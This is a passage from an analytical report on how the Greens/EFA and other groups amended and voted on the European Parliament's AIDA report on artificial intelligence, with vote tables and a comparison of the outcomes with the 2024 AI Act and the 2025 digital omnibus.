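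Parliament left facial recognition out of the adopted text but kept a passage on AI in law enforcement. The omission removed Voss's endorsement of facial recognition but did not commit Parliament to banning it.

### A board or an agency?

The Greens/EFA sometimes dealt with a dispute by leaving the question open, as in their amendments to paragraph 104. Voss called for a mechanism with adequate resources to supervise the future AI laws throughout the EU. He preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". The board would bring together national AI authorities, the European Data Protection Board and other bodies, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a consumer group and organisations that set technical standards.

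In Amendment 826, five Socialists called for an agency, arguing that it would be the most efficient and cost-effective solution because AI laws required expertise from many fields. The agency would review incident reports every year, issue technical guidance and help small firms comply.

The Socialists, however, were divided. Amendment 832, from Brando Benifei and seven colleagues, removed Voss's preference for a board without asking for an agency. Amendment 833, from Eva Kaili and four others, called for a board. Three Socialists, including Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, signed all three amendments, presumably because they cared more about strong supervision than about its exact form.

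Renew was divided too. Ansip and five colleagues "strongly" preferred a board and wanted private-sector representatives on it. An amendment headed by Dragoș Tudorache, which Ansip also signed, left out the comparison with an agency and referred to the board the Commission had already proposed. The Left kept Voss's preference for a board and his description of an agency as costly.

In Amendment 827, the Greens/EFA kept only the first part of Voss's paragraph:

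- They kept the call for a mechanism with adequate resources to supervise and enforce the AI laws uniformly across the EU.
- They deleted the preference for a board and the remark about the cost of an agency.
- They deleted the list of bodies that should be on the board.

Supporters of either model could accept this wording, which made it useful in a negotiation. But without the list, the paragraph no longer guaranteed a role for the Agency for Fundamental Rights or for consumers. The amendments from Benifei and Tudorache removed the objection to an agency but kept a role for both. In any case, the choice between a board and an agency would depend on the negotiations over the AI Act.

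### Regulatory sandboxes

The official draft already recommended sandboxes in two paragraphs on research. Voss described them there as areas, limited in time and space, for testing AI applications that carried some risk but could greatly benefit the public. He explained the idea more fully in the longer version, and he and 16 EPP colleagues tabled that explanation word for word as Amendment 839.

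The Greens/EFA's Amendment 838 is a shortened version of the same passage. Both amendments state that sandboxes would give developers a "unique chance" to experiment quickly outside the strict application of the rules, under the supervision of the authorities. Both describe them as places to "challenge existing legislation" and to test new business models under real-world conditions. The Greens/EFA left out two things:

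- the aim of finding "regulatory obstacles to innovation"
- the suggestion that new business models might bring greater benefits and protect users better than those for which the original rules were written.

The group almost certainly worked from the longer draft on Voss's website. Several of its other amendments follow that draft, sometimes more closely than the EPP's own amendments do. For example, Amendment 841, on technical standards, keeps the longer draft's phrase "these could then be combined with labelling schemes", which the EPP had reworded. In Amendment 972, the Greens/EFA asked for guidance on how to use "those mechanisms" to process data outside the EU, without saying which ones. The phrase makes sense only in Voss's text, where the previous sentence lists the mechanisms.

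The deletions in Amendment 838 make the passage only slightly less critical of regulation, since a company that uses a sandbox to challenge existing legislation will probably also look for rules that obstruct it. The group also removed a possible benefit for users, so not all of its changes favoured stronger protection.

The Greens/EFA proposed larger changes to the neighbouring paragraphs. Voss wanted partnerships between companies and public bodies to build Europe's principles and "industrial interests" into software. In Amendment 840, the group supported forums that consulted a wider range of people, and it replaced "industrial interests" with "societal and business interests". Voss also wanted industry to lead the development of voluntary standards. In Amendment 841, the Greens/EFA argued that standards should emerge from fair competition and that neither regulators nor established companies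 should dictate them.

The group was therefore willing to relax rules for experiments, even using Voss's wording, as long as public authorities supervised them. It was more concerned about who would shape the rules and standards that followed. Sandboxes remained in the adopted text, as both sides had wanted.

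## Why did the Greens/EFA vote for the report, and did it matter?

The Greens/EFA supported the report in committee and in plenary, where only two of their members abstained. They probably supported it because the negotiations had removed the parts of Voss's draft they disliked most. But the report would have passed without them, and there is little evidence that it changed the AI Act.

### The two votes

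AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Boeselager, Geese and van Sparrentak cast the group's three votes. On 3 May, after votes on amendments, the plenary adopted the resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The committee figures come from the European Parliament's minutes and the plenary figures from its roll call.

| Group | Committee (for / against / abstained) | Plenary: for | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
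|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 / 0 / 0 | 155 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| S&D | 6 / 0 / 0 | 132 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Renew | 5 / 0 / 0 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0 / 0 / 3 | 22 | 2 | 34 | 7 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 | 0 | 51 | 10 |
| The Left | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Members without a group | 2 / 0 / 0 | 25 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

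The resolution needed only a simple majority in plenary, meaning more votes for than against. If all 65 Greens/EFA members who took part had voted against it, it would still have passed by 432 votes to 99. In committee, the result would have been 22 to 5.

If the Greens/EFA and the Socialists had both voted against the report and no other votes had changed, it would still have passed, by 300 votes to 232 in plenary and by 16 to 11 in committee. But the six conservative and far-right committee members, who abstained, could then have defeated it in committee by 17 votes to 16 if they had also voted against it.

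The Greens/EFA therefore had no veto, but they could offer Voss a broader majority, which matters for a text with only political force. A resolution that passed narrowly against the centre-left would have been a poor statement of Parliament's position, especially with negotiations on the AI Act still to come. There is no direct evidence that Voss made concessions for this reason, but wanting a broader majority would explain why a group with three votes in committee got so much of its wording into the text.

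### The group's reasons

The plenary debated the report on the morning of the vote. The European Parliament's minutes show that Boeselager spoke on behalf of the Greens/EFA and that Geese and van Sparrentak spoke later, but they do not reproduce the speeches. Mangin's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030* reports that several members were worried about possible abuses of AI, such as surveillance and facial recognition in public spaces, but does not name them.

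Members can also explain their votes orally at the end of a sitting, but nobody did so for the AI report. Rosa D'Amato, a Greens/EFA member, explained her votes on fisheries and organic farming that day.

IEU Monitoring (2022) published statements on the plenary vote from the EPP, the S&D and Renew, but none from the Greens/EFA. The closest thing to a stated reason is a comment Boeselager made after the committee vote about access to data, but he was describing something the group had gained, which doesn't quite explain why it supported the whole report.

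The changes to the text may explain the group's vote more fully. The negotiators had removed the phrases "digital colony" and "fight for survival" and added the group's account of concentration in digital markets. Bertuzzi reported that they also removed Voss's calls for GDPR reform "upon the insistence of left-to-centre MEPs" and aligned the wording with the EU's data strategy. This supports the view that the Greens/EFA helped to remove those calls, though it does not distinguish their role from that of the Socialists.

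The Socialists supported the report while strongly objecting to some uses of AI. Ibán García del Blanco, their spokesperson in AIDA, called it "a very balanced report" but wanted a ban on AI surveillance at work. Brando Benifei said the group wanted to avoid a surveillance society "at any price" and would keep fighting biometric recognition in public spaces. The Greens/EFA may have reasoned similarly. The report did not endorse facial recognition, and voting for it left them free to seek a ban in the AI Act.

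The Greens/EFA could also vote for the text without accepting Voss's account of it. Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes him warning in the plenary debate that Europe could end up with "the status of digital colonies", although he and his EPP colleagues had proposed removing that phrase from the report. He also told the news site that the fragmented European market was the greatest barrier to innovation, because it held back investment and the exchange of data across borders.

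### Why did The Left refuse its support?

The Left cast 26 of the 34 votes against the resolution, and its other eight participating members abstained. In committee, Sandra Pereira and Pernando Barrena Arza had cast the only two votes against. They and their colleague Clare Daly spoke in the plenary debate.

The Left had criticised many of the same passages as the Greens/EFA, and the adopted text also met some of The Left's requests. Opposing views of Voss's draft therefore do not explain why the two groups voted differently.

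The Left may have given more weight to what remained from the draft. Bertuzzi wrote that the final report still emphasised the potential benefits of AI. The report also kept the risk-based approach and a passage on AI in law enforcement. A group could reasonably vote against the report because of this content, even if another group saw a large improvement on the draft. The voting figures cannot confirm this explanation, and the abstentions suggest that The Left's members did not entirely agree on how bad the text was.

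### Did the report influence the AI Act?

Members and officials disagreed from the start about whether the report would matter. Parliament said in a press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, that the report would "feed into" work on the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator in AIDA, wanted the Act to implement the report's main points. The parliamentary officials in Bertuzzi's article had been more sceptical.

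Some influence is plausible because several members besides Benifei and Tudorache worked on both texts. Voss was rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion, and van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky became the Greens/EFA's shadow rapporteurs in the two lead committees. They could use what they had learned in AIDA, but they could also have reached the same positions without it.

One of Voss's ideas from AIDA came up again on 30 June 2022, when the two lead committees discussed about 3,000 amendments to the Act. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that he proposed a "European Council for Artificial Intelligence", an idea it noted was already in the AIDA report. The council, apparently the European AI Board under another name, could include the national authorities or take on tasks that might otherwise go to an agency.

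But the Commission had already proposed a board, sandboxes and a risk-based approach before Voss wrote his draft. Its proposal is a simpler explanation for their presence in the final law than AIDA's report.

### The same disputes in the AI Act

Voss kept complaining about data protection after AIDA dropped his calls for GDPR reform. He told Mangin in *‘AI Act’, Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR*, an interview held between the committee and plenary votes, of his concern that the GDPR would make it harder to provide AI systems with good data. In the June debate he argued that sandboxes could supply the data needed for training, a purpose that the Greens/EFA had not mentioned in their AIDA amendment.

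Members also disagreed about which systems the Act should cover. Voss wanted to exclude certain static algorithms, while Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, wanted to cover "the widest possible area". The Socialists and several other groups wanted organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Benifei said the Commission's proposal lacked this requirement. A ban on biometric recognition had broad support.

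Geese, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky tabled their amendments to the Act together with Alviina Alametsä, Finnish Green. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), dated 8 May 2023, contains 14 of their amendments to the first two articles, which set out the law's purpose and scope. Three of these were identical to proposals from other members or committees:

- On the provision about transparency rules, the four Greens had the same amendment as Vitanov's group of Socialists and the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache.
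- They proposed deleting the exemption for military AI, as did members of The Left and the Legal Affairs Committee.
- They proposed deleting an exemption for foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation. Socialists, members of The Left, two Renew members and four members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group all proposed the same deletion.

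On these two articles, Voss and his EPP colleagues repeatedly tabled the same amendments as Renew, but never the same one as the Greens/EFA. The division was much like the one in AIDA, where the Greens/EFA had worked mainly with the Socialists. The procedure was also similar, with a compromise amendment covering both articles and all 14 Greens/EFA amendments due to lapse if the committees adopted it.

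The negotiations took much longer than Parliament had expected. At the time of the AIDA vote, Parliament planned to hold the joint committee vote on the Act in late September 2022, but the draft voting list dates from more than seven months later.

On 14 June 2023, the plenary adopted its position for the negotiations with the member states. In *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), the Greens/EFA group announced that members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance" in public spaces, and took credit for safeguards on fundamental rights and environmental standards. The group had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but the ban was a much clearer success than the outcome in AIDA, where the negotiators had merely left facial recognition out.

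The final law, adopted in 2024, was less favourable to the group on that point:

| Dispute in AIDA | Position in AIDA | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time facial recognition by the police | Voss wanted to allow it in select locations for serious crimes | Article 5 prohibits it in public spaces, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing persons, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects of listed serious crimes |
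| "Complete and free of errors" as a requirement for training data | Voss wanted to revisit it, the Greens/EFA opposed this, and some Renew members wanted it only as an objective | Article 10 requires data for high-risk systems to meet this standard "to the best extent possible" |
| Board or agency | Voss preferred a board, and the Greens/EFA left the question open | Article 65 creates a board of member states' representatives, alongside an AI Office within the Commission |
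| GDPR | Voss wanted to revise it, and the Greens/EFA wanted to enforce it better | Article 2 leaves the GDPR in force |

The exceptions in Article 5 are closer to Voss's proposal in AIDA than to the full ban Parliament adopted in 2023, although they come with conditions such as prior authorisation by a court or an independent authority. The wording on training data resembles the Renew members' proposal. On data protection, the law mostly follows the approach the Greens/EFA defended, but Article 59 allows developers in sandboxes to reuse personal data for certain AI systems in the public interest, a limited version of the use Voss described in June 2022.

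The law also requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. It keeps an exemption for military AI, which the Greens/EFA had tried to delete. It also keeps the exemption for foreign authorities, if they provide adequate safeguards.

The Greens/EFA nevertheless welcomed Parliament's vote in a press release, in which Lagodinsky called the Act "a quantum leap". As with the AIDA report, the group welcomed a text that contained only part of what it had asked for.

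### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending both laws as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. Under the proposed GDPR changes, data would count as personal only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person concerned. The changes would also confirm that companies may rely on "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data, subject to safeguards. For the AI Act, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

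The Commission's plans followed Voss's view that the GDPR itself needed changing, which the Greens/EFA had opposed in AIDA. Unlike Voss in 2021, the Commission did not propose replacing data minimisation.

The European Greens, a party separate from the parliamentary group, defended the existing laws in a draft resolution on digital policy. In *Amendments to R4*, the party's committee called the AI Act and other digital laws "Europe's answer to the power of Big Tech" and wanted authorities to enforce them. The party accepted this passage and added the GDPR to the list.

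The party had, however, come closer to Voss on who controls the technology. It warned in its draft that non-EU companies controlled the servers on which over 90 per cent of European data was stored, and that this dependence threatened Europe's "sovereignty, security and democracy". The German Greens proposed adding economic competitiveness to the list, and the party accepted this with the wording "sustainable economic competitiveness". In AIDA, the Greens/EFA had argued that dominant firms did the same harm wherever they had their headquarters. The party still wanted to limit the power of large platforms, but it now also treated their location as a problem.
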